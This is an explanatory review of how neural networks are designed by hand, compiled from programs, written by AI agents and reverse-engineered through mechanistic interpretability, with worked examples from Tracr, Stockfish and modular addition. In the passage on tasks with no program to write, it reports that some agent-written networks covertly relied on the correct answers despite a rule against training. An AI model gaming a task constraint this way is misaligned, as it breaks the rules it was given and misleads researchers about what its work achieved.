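# Designing and verifying neural networks from understood mechanisms

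## What it means to build or check a network from its mechanisms

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, called weights. It turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into numbers and passes them through layers of simple arithmetic to produce an output. Large networks have billions of weights, and people choose a procedure to set them instead of setting them by hand.

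Unlike someone who designs a pump, someone who trains a language model usually can't say which part does what. Developers design the training process, but in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms that come out of it (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). A mechanism here means the internal steps by which identifiable parts of a network produce a given behaviour. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to work out those steps from a trained network's insides. The evidence on whether engineers could build networks from mechanisms they understand, or at least check finished networks by examining their mechanisms, is scattered and of very uneven strength.

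### What people choose and what training finds

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list four things that people specify. One is the architecture, the general form of the function f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ stands for all the weights together. Another is the data. Then comes the objective, a formula L(θ) that measures how badly the network does on the data (engineers call it the loss). Last is the learning rule, which in its simplest form is

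θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

The gradient, ∇L, gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight increases. The rule moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and η sets the size of the step. Engineers start from random weights and repeat this many times. This method is called gradient descent, and the specific version of the rule is called the optimiser.

In a network with one weight, w, the output is w times the input. If the right answer for the input 2 is 6, the loss is (2w − 6)². At w = 1 the loss is 16 and the gradient is −16, so with a learning rate of η = 0.1 the weight moves to 2.6. The next step takes it to 2.92. Training is moving the weight toward 3, a value nobody set by hand. The result is easy to interpret with one weight but not with billions, and a loss of this kind measures only the network's output, not how the network computes it.

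A finished network combines components whose mechanisms people designed with components whose mechanisms were learned in training. Simon and colleagues point out that researchers can record every weight and intermediate value, so networks are hard to understand because they are complex, not because anything in them is hidden.

### A network small enough to follow by hand

Most current language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, the transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this list as a running sum, in which each layer reads from the list, computes something and adds the result back in.

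Suppose a network has to close a quotation in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. Each token starts as four numbers: (1, 0, 0, 0) for a single mark, (0, 1, 0, 0) for a double mark and (0, 0, 0, 0) for any ordinary word.

The first layer has two neurons. A neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and applies a fixed function to the total. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Neuron A computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂), which is 1 for either kind of mark. Neuron B computes ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which is 1 for a double mark and 0 for a single one, because ReLU(−1) = 0. The layer adds A's result to the third number and B's to the fourth. A double mark is now (0, 1, 1, 1), a single mark is (1, 0, 1, 0), and words are still all zeros. The network computes these values,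 called activations, anew for each input, while the weights stay the same.

Next comes an attention head, a part that moves information from one token to another. It gives each token so far a score, converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and copies over a mixture of the tokens' numbers in those proportions. In symbols, the head adds

W_O Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_V xⱼ

to token i. Here Aᵢⱼ is the share that token j gets, and the weights W_V and W_O settle what the head copies and where it puts it. Let the score be four times a token's third number. (In a real transformer it also depends on the token doing the reading.) If the text so far is a double mark and the word "hello", the mark scores 4 and the word 0, so the shares are e⁴/(e⁴ + 1) ≈ 0.98 and 0.02. The head copies the fourth number, and the one belonging to "hello" goes from 0 to 0.98. Finally the network doubles that and subtracts 1. The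 answer, 0.96, is positive, which stands for a double mark. With a single mark at the start the head would have copied 0, and the answer would have been −1, for a single mark.

This layout comes from OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), which describes a trained model that closes quotations in much the same way. One neuron detects any quotation mark, another tells the two kinds apart, and an attention step in a later layer copies the kind to the end. Gradient descent found that model's weights, and researchers worked out afterwards what the weights did.

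### Train, test, adjust

Developers can't work out a large network's weights by reasoning, so they test design choices by experiment. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes this process for SmolLM3, a language model with 3 billion weights. The team started from an architecture that already worked, changed one thing, trained a small version, and compared the scores. It kept the change only if it helped, then tested the next change against the new baseline.

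According to the playbook, all this testing is necessary because intuition is often wrong. For instance, training on scientific papers can make small models worse, even though the papers seem like ideal training text. The tests can be misleading too. Some changes that help a small model do nothing for a big one, and the team had to restart a training run after a trillion tokens.

The leading laboratories run a bigger version of the same loop. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers designing improvements, writing evaluations, testing at scale, catching bugs and bad behaviour during training, and merging the winning ideas into a main run. AI agents now do much of this work, about 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday by mid-August 2026. They make the loop faster but don't change its basic steps.

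Goodfire's February 2026 essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* calls this "guess-and-check". It likens training to an open-loop system, one that doesn't measure its results as it runs and correct for them, like a toaster on a timer. Goodfire is developing an alternative commercially, which is a reason to discount its criticism somewhat. But Simon and colleagues, who have no such product and believe a theory is coming, concede in April 2026 that "theory plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning". Both make a partial exception for scaling laws, formulas that predict how the loss falls as models and datasets grow.

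The loop has produced every leading language model, but it gives no reason to expect a model to handle an untested input well.

### Design and verification

The phrase "understanding a network" covers two aims, design and verification. Design means choosing a mechanism and then producing a network that has it. Verification means confirming a property of a network from its internals, however the network was made.

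Choosing every weight deliberately does not guarantee a correct network. The quotation network was built this way, and it has a bug. If n ordinary words follow the opening mark, each word scores 0 but still takes a small share, so the mark's share is e⁴/(e⁴ + n), where e⁴ is about 54.6. The final answer for a double mark is positive only while the mark's share is more than half, which means up to 54 words. At the 55th word, the network starts closing double quotations with single marks. Conversely, a proof can establish something about a trained network that nobody designed.

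Design also comes in degrees. Goodfire describes a wide range of approaches between accepting any algorithm that gives the right outputs and writing the program by hand. It hopes to work within that range by using a network's internals to guide its training.

### How much a result can bear

"The network finds the opening mark and copies its kind to the end" is a partial explanation. It is accurate and would help anyone who wanted to modify the network, but a reader could not predict from it that the network has trouble at 55 words. Two prominent research teams have stopped making complete explanations their main goal. Google DeepMind's team announced that it was turning away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports a similar shift at Anthropic towards work that is useful for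 safety now or will be within about 18 months.

A prediction that can fail is worth more. For example, the weights of one network imply that it will get double quotations wrong from the 55th word on, and anyone can run the network to check. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes mechanistic work as proposing internal variables, deriving predictions from them, and then intervening on the model to test those predictions. Sharkey and colleagues go further and include prediction in their definition of understanding. A mechanistic estimate is also a prediction, in which someone deduces a network's average behaviour from its weights without running it on sample inputs.

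A guarantee covers every input in a stated set. It requires a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do, and a proof that the network meets it. Formal verification supplies the proof. For the quotation network, the specification might be that the network must choose the matching mark when given one opening mark followed by 1 to 54 ordinary words. The inequality above proves that the network meets this specification. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, that one line of algebra covers more than 10²⁵⁰ different texts, but it doesn't cover a text of 55 words or one with an apostrophe in the middle.

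A guarantee doesn't require understanding, but understanding can make a proof practical. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, from ARC, a research group that looks for mathematical explanations of networks, works through a small logic circuit with eight true-or-false inputs that always outputs TRUE. One can prove this by trying all 256 input combinations, or by noticing that the bottom half of the circuit is the exact negation of the top half and that an OR gate joins them, so the output must be TRUE. With a hundred inputs, the first method would need about 10³⁰ trials, but the second would still work.

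Suppose ordinary testing shows that the quotation network gets 1,000 randomly chosen texts right. We can then be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 0.3% on texts drawn in the same way. But if those texts average six words, the test will miss the bug. The test shows the network's outputs but not how they arise, so it isn't even a partial explanation. It also gives no grounds for predicting what happens on longer texts, and it can't provide a guarantee because it leaves nearly all possible inputs untried. Sharkey and colleagues argue more generally that a finite set of evaluations cannot fully capture behaviour that appears only in unforeseen circumstances. Researchers still use tests to find out whether a mechanistic prediction is right.

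### Terms for the insides of a trained network

In the quotation network, the third number always means "this is a quotation mark". A property of the input that a network represents internally is called a feature, and here each feature has its own place. This is rarely true of trained networks, where a single neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated things.

The usual explanation for this is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by overlapping unrelated ones. For example, two numbers can store three features if each feature is represented by an arrow on a page, with the arrows 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, a neuron that reads along its arrow gets 1. Neurons reading along the other two arrows get −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0, so all three features are read correctly. If two features are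 present at strength 1, each reads as 0.5 instead. The method works as long as features seldom occur together. Whether real networks rely on superposition is disputed. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises press coverage of a claim by Goodfire's Nick Cammarata that researchers have misinterpreted the tangled features, and of the doubts about that claim.

A sparse autoencoder is based on the assumption of superposition. It is a second network that researchers train to rewrite the first network's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. Its encoder turns the activations into a much wider layer in which most entries are 0, and its decoder is trained to rebuild the original activations from the nonzero entries. The features on the list are candidates for those the first network uses, and researchers still have to check them.

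A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers say carries out one behaviour. OpenAI requires that the circuit still do the task after researchers remove the rest of the model, and that the model fail at the task after they delete the circuit.

Deleting parts in this way is called ablation, which means replacing a part's activation with a fixed or substitute value to see what depends on it. (Hugging Face and others who train models also use the word, in an unrelated sense, for a small comparison run.) Ablation needs care because the result can depend on which inputs are tested. If we set neuron A to 0 and test the quotation network on single marks, the answer is still −1, so neuron A looks useless. But if we test it on a double mark and one word, the two tokens get equal shares and the answer drops to 0, which indicates neither kind of mark.

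Someone who ran only the single-mark test would have reached a simple but false explanation. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation or circuit matches what the network does. Sharkey and colleagues warn that faithful explanations are often hard to tell from merely plausible ones, and they list several that looked convincing but later turned out to be wrong.

### What could settle the question

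Hand-written networks can show that a chosen mechanism works when written into weights, but not that training would find it. Taking trained networks apart gives evidence about whether they contain mechanisms people can follow, and networks trained to be readable show what is given up to have such mechanisms. Work on proofs can settle whether a property holds across a whole set of inputs, and how large a network can get before proof becomes impractical. Estimates of a network's behavior from its weights are a harder test of understanding, because they have to compete with simply running the network and counting the results.

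Interventions matter most for design. If changing a mechanism changes the behaviour as predicted, and changes nothing else, engineers have some reason to trust their account of that mechanism. Audits of large models can show whether inspecting internals catches faults that testing misses in systems people use. Engineers could use laws of training to identify which choices they can calculate instead of finding by trial and error. The history of other engineering fields may show how much builders needed to understand before their products became dependable, which could be less than expected.

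## Networks written by hand, and the parts of a trained network that people design

A network that returns the larger of two numbers is small enough to write out in full. It relies on the identity

max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b)

If a is larger, the ReLU gives a − b, and adding b leaves a. If b is larger, the ReLU gives 0 and b remains. One snag is that b has to get through the hidden layer (the neurons between input and output), where a ReLU would turn a negative b into 0. Using ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b) in place of b avoids this, because at least one of the two terms is always 0 and the other carries the value. The network therefore needs three hidden units:

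h₁ = ReLU(a − b), h₂ = ReLU(b), h₃ = ReLU(−b)

Its output is h₁ + h₂ − h₃. With a = 3 and b = 5, the units hold 0, 5 and 0, and the output is 5. With a = 2 and b = −4, the units hold 6, 0 and 4, and the output is 2. Algebra can prove that the output is correct for every other pair too, apart from a computer's rounding errors.

Every weight here is 1, −1 or 0, and each was chosen for a reason. People have since taken this method much further, first with programming languages designed for it and recently with AI agents that write the weights.

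### From a program to weights

Writing a transformer one weight at a time is tedious. In *Thinking Like Transformers*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) designed a small language, RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), whose operations match what a transformer's parts can do. A program starts with two sequences, the tokens and their positions, which are called indices and counted from 0. Elementwise operations change each entry separately, as a transformer's ordinary neuron layers do. Two more operations, select and aggregate, together move information between positions, as an attention head does. Select compares every position with every other and makes a grid of true and false values. For each position, aggregate then averages the values at the places marked true.

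This short program computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x:

```
is_x  = 1 if tokens == "x" else 0
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac  = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the text "xacx" it runs as follows.

| Position | Tokens that prevs selects | Their is_x values | frac |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | x, a | 1, 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | x, a, c | 1, 0, 0 | 1/3 |
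| 3 | x, a, c, x | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 |

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built a compiler that turns such programs into weights. Tracr first works out which operations depend on which and lists every value each variable could take, which is possible only because the user fixes the vocabulary and the maximum length beforehand. It then turns each elementwise operation into a layer of neurons and each select-aggregate pair into an attention head. Finally, it assigns these to the transformer's layers, reserves a separate part of the residual stream for each variable, and fills in the weight matrices.

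For the x-counting program, the residual stream has 14 numbers per token. Twelve encode the input, including a constant 1 and a marker for the start of the text, and the other two hold is_x and frac. The neuron layer reads the entry for "this token is x" and writes 1 or 0 into is_x. The attention head's scoring weights give a high score to every pair of positions where prevs is true. The weights that determine what the head copies, W_V and W_O, together form a single connection from is_x to frac. At position 3, the four tokens each get about a quarter of the attention, so the head writes ¼ × (1 + 0 + 0 + 1) = ½. Two of the finished model's four layers do nothing, because Tracr's transformers have to start with an attention layer and alternate attention and neuron layers.

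Lindner and colleagues compiled programs for every task in the RASP paper, including sorting and checking balanced brackets, after altering a few of the programs. They see the compiled models mainly as a way to test new tools for explaining networks, because each model's mechanism is already known. They call this test a minimum bar, since a tool that passes may still fail on a trained network.

Later compilers differ in what they translate. ALTA turns if-then rules into layers of neurons, with one hidden unit per rule, as *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) explains. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) uses its own language, PSL, for decoder transformers.

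The older compilers are hard to apply to current language models. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) points out that RASP and Tracr assume fixed position numbers, constant terms in the neuron layers and no rescaling between layers, none of which holds in modern designs. Its method writes exact logic circuits directly into a pretrained language model. According to *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026), other compilers have put a processor and a file system into Qwen3.5, a family of open-weight models. LM2 compiles a small trained network into extra layers of a larger one. The copy is exact, but the small network's weights came from training, so the copy can still contain a mechanism that nobody understands.

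### Whether training finds the same program

A compiled model proves that the architecture has room for an algorithm, but gradient descent might settle on another.

Weiss and colleagues trained a transformer to report, for each token, how many distinct tokens occur as often as that token does. They rewarded the network both for right answers and for attention patterns that matched their RASP program. It reached 99.9% accuracy, and its attention looked much like the program's. They report that without the second reward, training found the RASP solution only occasionally.

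Lindner and colleagues got a more worrying result when they compressed compiled models into fewer dimensions. They froze the compiled weights and trained only a matrix that mapped between the full residual stream and a narrower one, penalising differences from the original model's outputs at each layer. The x-counting model went from 14 dimensions to 6 without losing performance. A sorting model also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs no longer matched the original's (the average cosine similarity was about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction). The compiled version had stored each token's destination as a row of on-off entries, while the compressed version seems to store it as one number. Gradient descent changed the mechanism even though the set-up was meant to preserve it, and the accuracy score did not reveal the change.

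*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) rewrote small trained transformers as RASP programs, then intervened on them to find a small part that was enough for the task. When the transformers could cope with inputs longer than any they saw in training, this often recovered a short, readable program. The tasks were algorithmic puzzles and artificial languages, where such programs are known to exist, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary text.

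*Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) avoided the problem by restricting the network before training it. People fix the kinds of rule that each part can hold, and gradient descent selects among them, so a discrete program fully describes the trained network. This also makes automatic checking possible. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) cites a tool that translates these programs into logical formulae for the Z3 solver.

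### Rebuilding a learned mechanism by hand

In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues began with InceptionV1, a trained image classifier in which a family of ten neurons responds to curves, each neuron to a different orientation. Once they thought they knew how these neurons worked, they built replacements from scratch. Rohin Shah reports in the Alignment Newsletter that one of the researchers set the weights without looking at the original network's.

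The mechanism starts with filters for edges at particular angles, which feed line detectors. The line detectors feed rough curve detectors, and both feed the final curve detectors. At each stage, a detector has positive weights from the detectors whose shapes lie along its tangent. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but most are rotated copies of one pattern, so by Shah's estimate there is only about a fiftieth as much to understand.

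The handmade detectors responded to drawn curves of many sizes and orientations approximately as the natural ones did. Shah notes that, unlike the natural ones, they were not robust to colours and textures. So the team had understood the main idea of the mechanism but missed some of what makes it work on photographs. The comparison tested only the detectors, not how well InceptionV1 would classify images with the handmade weights.

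The rebuild also couldn't show whether the ten neurons were the right things to copy. Researchers later used sparse autoencoders to find curve detectors that the neuron family lacks (*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, 2024). *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) argues that the neurons and the autoencoder's features both give a fragmented view of one continuous representation of a curve's orientation, and that the neurons leave gaps in it. Successfully reconstructing some parts of a network gives good evidence about those parts, but it can't show that the researchers divided the network up correctly.

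### Agents that write weights

Until recently, building networks by hand took so much labour that it was limited to small demonstrations. In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, could write the weights of working networks directly. The best-known of these networks plays a miniature version of the arcade game Breakout. Astra wrote its 20,486 weights in a single reply, without being able to run code or test the network.

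The network scored 517 points, against 25 for a network that the team had trained by trial and error for 500 million steps. That baseline was probably weak. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) note in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* that a tuned training run in earlier work scored 679, although its set-up may have differed. When they repeated the experiment, their networks scored 514, 550 and 307. To rule out recall from training data, they also asked for networks to play mirrored and upside-down versions of Breakout, and these networks averaged 515.

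Only 815 of the original network's weights are nonzero. Its first layer computes where the ball will land relative to the paddle, and its second moves the paddle there. Goworek and colleagues gave one of their own Breakout networks to two language models, which could analyse the weights but not run the network, and asked for an equivalent Python program. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. The programs also showed that the network does not use the bricks. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) describes these networks as hand-designed programs compiled into weights, and the decompiling results support this description.

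In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had agents write transformers for 13 algorithmic tasks, such as multiplication, sorting and tidying up dates. The agents could revise their networks after seeing the scores but could not train them. Every run with the strongest agent, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 100% on 2,000 new examples.

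One of these networks finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 999. It repeatedly replaces the pair (A, B) with (|A − B|, min(A, B)), which leaves the greatest common divisor unchanged. For 84 and 36 the pairs run (48, 36), (12, 36), (24, 12), (12, 12), (0, 12) and (12, 0), and the answer is 12. Three ReLU units are enough for one step, much as in the maximum network:

|A − B| = ReLU(A − B) + ReLU(B − A)

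min(A, B) = ReLU(B) − ReLU(B − A)

The agent repeated its block 1,000 times, which is exactly the number needed. Each step lowers the sum of the pair by the smaller number, which is at least 1 until one number is 0, so no pair of numbers below 1,000 needs more than 1,000 steps. The pair (999, 1) needs all 1,000. This argument covers every allowed input, but it assumes that the rest of the network reads and writes the digits correctly.

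To test whether their networks were understandable, Mehta and colleagues had an agent describe each one in at most 200 words and a fresh session rebuild it from the description. All the rebuilt algorithmic networks scored 100%, but so did networks that a control session wrote without a description, so the scores are weak evidence that the descriptions helped. The networks' sizes are better evidence that the descriptions conveyed a good deal of the design. The rebuilt networks had on average 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals, and the controls had 2,043 times as many.

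### Tasks with no program to write

All these successes are on tasks that already had a known algorithm. Weiss and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that they did not expect anyone to write a strong language model or a translation system in RASP, because people can't write one in any programming language.

Handwritten digits show the difficulty at a small scale. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a digit classifier under the same conditions as the Breakout network. It wrote detectors for strokes, loops and bars, followed by a layer that matched them against several imagined versions of each digit. The three networks it wrote averaged 49.6% on the test images. Choosing the digit whose average image is closest gives 82.0%, and ordinary training of the same architecture gives 96.7%. The handmade networks did well on 0s and 1s but recognized only about a fifth of the 9s. Astra's description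 of a 9 left out most of the ways people write one.

Agents did somewhat better on language tasks when they could revise their work. One network from Mehta and colleagues classifies sentences as positive or negative. It checks for 1,515 hand-written word patterns, looks back for a word such as "not", and flips the positive evidence that follows it. Their best agent's networks sorted questions into six types with 87.3% accuracy, but did worse than always giving the most common answer when deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. The language networks needed about 190,000 parameters, while the smallest algorithmic ones needed a few hundred. Mehta and colleagues conclude that writing deep hierarchies of features without training remains an open problem.

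The rule against training was also hard to enforce. When the researchers reran the code with altered task data, they found that the weights in 50 versions written by Claude Sonnet 5.5, a smaller model, depended on the correct answers. They excluded these versions from the results.

When a program exists, ordinary code is usually the better choice. In Goworek and colleagues' tests, every model's Python players scored higher than its networks. Hand-written weights are useful when a network is needed for another reason, such as testing interpretability tools.

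### Designed parts inside learned systems

Engineers can usually design some parts of a network by hand and train the rest. Convolution, the standard building block of image networks, is an example.

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every place:

y(i, j) = Σ w(u, v) · x(i + u, j + v)

Here x(i, j) is the brightness of the pixel in row i and column j, and the sum runs over the cells (u, v) of the filter. A 3 × 3 filter has nine weights, whereas a layer that connected every pixel of a 28 × 28 image to every pixel of an output of the same size would need 614,656.

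The design builds in the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. If the image moves k columns to the right, every x(i, j) becomes x(i, j − k), and the formula gives y(i, j − k), which is the old output moved by k columns. Except near the edges of the image, this holds for any weights, so no one has to inspect the learned weights to confirm it. A network without convolution might have to learn a separate copy of each detector for every location, and an inspector would have to check them all. InceptionV1 is convolutional, so it didn't have to learn this property. Its designers built in nothing similar for rotation, so the network had to learn its rotated curve detectors separately.

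### Stockfish

The chess engine Stockfish consists of a search, which explores moves and replies, and an evaluation, which scores the positions the search reaches. For years, people wrote both by hand. The evaluation was a long formula that gave credit for things like extra pieces and a safe king.

In 2020 the developers added a small neural network, known as NNUE, to evaluate positions, and they first released it in Stockfish 12. By August of that year it had added around 100 Elo points (the usual measure of chess strength), according to the Chess Programming Wiki. A player with a 100-point lead has an expected score of about 64% against the weaker player. For a time the engine kept the old formula for lopsided positions, where speed mattered more than accuracy, and this hybrid added about 20 more points.

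Stockfish's developers deleted the hand-written evaluation in July 2023. In a note reproduced in *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux* (2023), they described it as probably the best of its kind and roughly a quarter of the program's code. They had kept it through five releases in case it suggested new inputs for the network or improvements to the search, but it never did. Removing it lowered the engine's rating by 2.35 ± 1.1 Elo points in a test of 100,000 games, recorded in Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*. Stockfish 16.1 was the first release without it, according to the project's notes, though the wiki gives Stockfish 16. Version 16.1 was still up to 27 Elo points stronger than its predecessor, and it had a second, smaller network for easily decided positions, which were the only ones the hand-written evaluation had still been used for before its removal.

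### The Bitter Lesson

The computer scientist Richard Sutton named this pattern in a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. He argues that researchers keep building their own knowledge into AI systems, that this helps at first but later holds the systems back, and that general methods that can use ever more computing power eventually perform better. He identifies two such methods, search and learning.

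Stockfish's evaluation closely fits Sutton's argument. Experts refined a formula for years, but a learned network overtook it, and the formula eventually contributed only about two points. The digit classifiers also fit. People wrote Stockfish's search too, but that is consistent with the argument because Sutton counts search among the general methods.

The engine still uses human chess knowledge, however. Stockfish 18 gave the network new inputs that describe threats on the board, and that release was up to 46 points stronger than Stockfish 17, though other changes may have contributed. Stockfish 19 removed the threat inputs that proved redundant and gained up to 44 more points. People still choose the network's inputs and test whether each choice makes the engine stronger. Convolution is also a small piece of human knowledge, and networks that use it still learn most of what they do through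 training.

Sutton's argument is about performance, not whether anyone can check a part. A hand-designed part can perform worse than a learned one and still be easier to check. Anyone could look up the penalty for a weak pawn in the old chess evaluation function. The network that replaced it plays better but has no such entry.

A designed part can also limit what a learned part can do. In Stockfish, ordinary code generates the legal moves, and the network only scores positions. The quality of the engine's moves depends on the network's weights, but if the move-generating code is correct, no set of weights can make the engine play an illegal move. A programmer can verify this without examining the network.

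## Taking trained networks apart

Researchers who take a trained network apart have no source program to compare it with, so they have to guess the mechanism from the weights and activations and then test the guess. One of their most complete successes is with a small transformer that does a kind of addition.

### Addition on a circle

In modular addition, numbers start again from 0 when they reach a fixed limit, the modulus, as hours do on a clock. With a modulus of 113, 100 + 20 gives 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the possible sums with this modulus. The network first memorised those sums and got the others wrong. Much later in training it became accurate on the others too, a delayed improvement researchers call grokking.

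Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network places each number on a circle and adds angles. The arithmetic is easier to follow with a modulus of 7, where one step around the circle is w = 360/7 ≈ 51.4 degrees. Take 4 + 5. The network starts by looking up each number's position on the circle:

4 → (cos 4w, sin 4w) = (−0.901, −0.434)

5 → (cos 5w, sin 5w) = (−0.223, −0.975)

The attention heads and neurons then multiply these values together and combine the products, following two identities from school trigonometry:

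cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb) = 0.200 − 0.423 = −0.223

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb) = 0.097 + 0.878 = 0.975

Finally, the output weights give every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score is highest, at 1, when c is at the same place on the circle as a + b. Here the answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.623, and the rest score less than 0. The network outputs 2, the remainder when 9 is divided by 7.

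With 113 positions on the circle, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, barely less than the right answer's 1. The real network separates them more clearly by using five circles at once. One step covers 14/113 of a turn on the first circle, and 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 on the others. If the five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours score about −2.

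Nanda and colleagues tested this account by ablation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's outputs raised the loss sharply. Keeping only those five lowered it by about 70%, so the rest was mostly noise. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas made of sines and cosines, which raised the loss by only about 3%. This is strong evidence, but the researchers fitted the formulas to the neurons' activations rather than deriving them from the weights. Others have since turned accounts of this kind into compact proofs about small networks.

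### The same sums by another method

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a similar transformer whose attention heads had to give every token equal weight. It learned the same task with a different algorithm. They call the angle-adding method the Clock and the new one the Pizza.

The Pizza network also puts numbers on circles, but it takes the point midway between the two numbers:

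½(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2)

The same holds with sines in place of the second cosine. The direction of the midpoint from the centre is enough to work out the sum. Its distance from the centre depends on how far apart the two numbers are, and this affects the final scores, which are roughly

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

With a modulus of 7, the sums 1 + 1, 4 + 5 and 3 + 6 all give 2. A Clock network scores the answer 2 equally in all three cases. A Pizza network with one circle would score it 1.00, 0.90 and 0.22, so Pizza networks need several circles to make up for the low scores. Both networks get the sums right, so researchers can tell them apart by their pattern of scores but not by their accuracy.

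When Zhong and colleagues varied the network's width and attention strength, training produced sometimes one algorithm and sometimes the other, and some networks ran both in parallel. An explanation of one trained network may therefore be wrong for another that looks almost the same. McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both algorithms are versions of a single, more abstract one. If so, whether two networks work the same way depends on how much detail one needs.

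### One small habit of GPT-2

Modular addition has an exact answer and a known mathematical structure. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) instead studies ordinary English. It examines how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, continues sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model nearly always gives "Mary", the indirect object, a higher probability than "John".

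The circuit uses 26 of the model's 144 attention heads to carry out a rule that a programmer could write in one line: choose the name that occurs once. One group of heads detects that "John" has appeared twice. Another group carries this information to the end of the sentence and steers attention away from "John". Heads called name movers then attend to the remaining name and copy it. Some heads in the circuit make the right answer less likely, and backup heads take over when researchers ablate the main name movers.

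To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced all other heads' activations with averages from similar sentences. The circuit kept 87% of the margin by which GPT-2 prefers "Mary" to "John". This percentage is less reliable because such scores change considerably with the method of ablation, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*.

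Testing a prediction gave better support for this explanation. If the circuit works by detecting a repeated name, then mentioning Mary a second time should cause more errors. When the researchers added a sentence that did this, GPT-2 ranked the wrong name higher in about 23% of cases, up from under 1%.

However, Wang and colleagues kept all the MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, the layers of ordinary neurons) running without explaining them. These layers hold about two-thirds of the weights in each block of the model. The test sentences also came from a small set of templates, so the result explains one behavior in one kind of sentence.

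### Several explanations can pass the same tests

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether tests of this sort pick out a single explanation. They borrowed the statistical term "identifiability" for the case where only one explanation passes. They trained a network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. With two hidden layers of three neurons each, the network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

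Researchers found 85 different circuits that each computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then tried to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose value followed from the gates before it. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent readings.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for its steps inside the network. In each intervention, they changed a step in the algorithm, made the matching change to the network's activations, and checked whether the algorithm and the network gave the same output. They tried only two algorithms. Both passed perfectly, and together the two algorithms fitted the network in 159 different ways.

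A small hand-made example shows how this can happen. Let a and b be 0 or 1, and build a network with four neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(a + b), h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1), h₃ = ReLU(a − b), h₄ = ReLU(b − a)

The network's output is ½(h₁ − 2h₂) + ½(h₃ + h₄), and anything above 0.25 counts as true. Neurons h₁ and h₂ compute "at least one, but not both", while h₃ and h₄ compute "a without b, or b without a". With either pair deleted, the network still gets every case right, because the remaining pair contributes 0.5 when the answer is true and 0 when it is false. One researcher could therefore report the first algorithm and another the second, each with a perfect score, even though the network runs both.

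The problem got worse in larger networks. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

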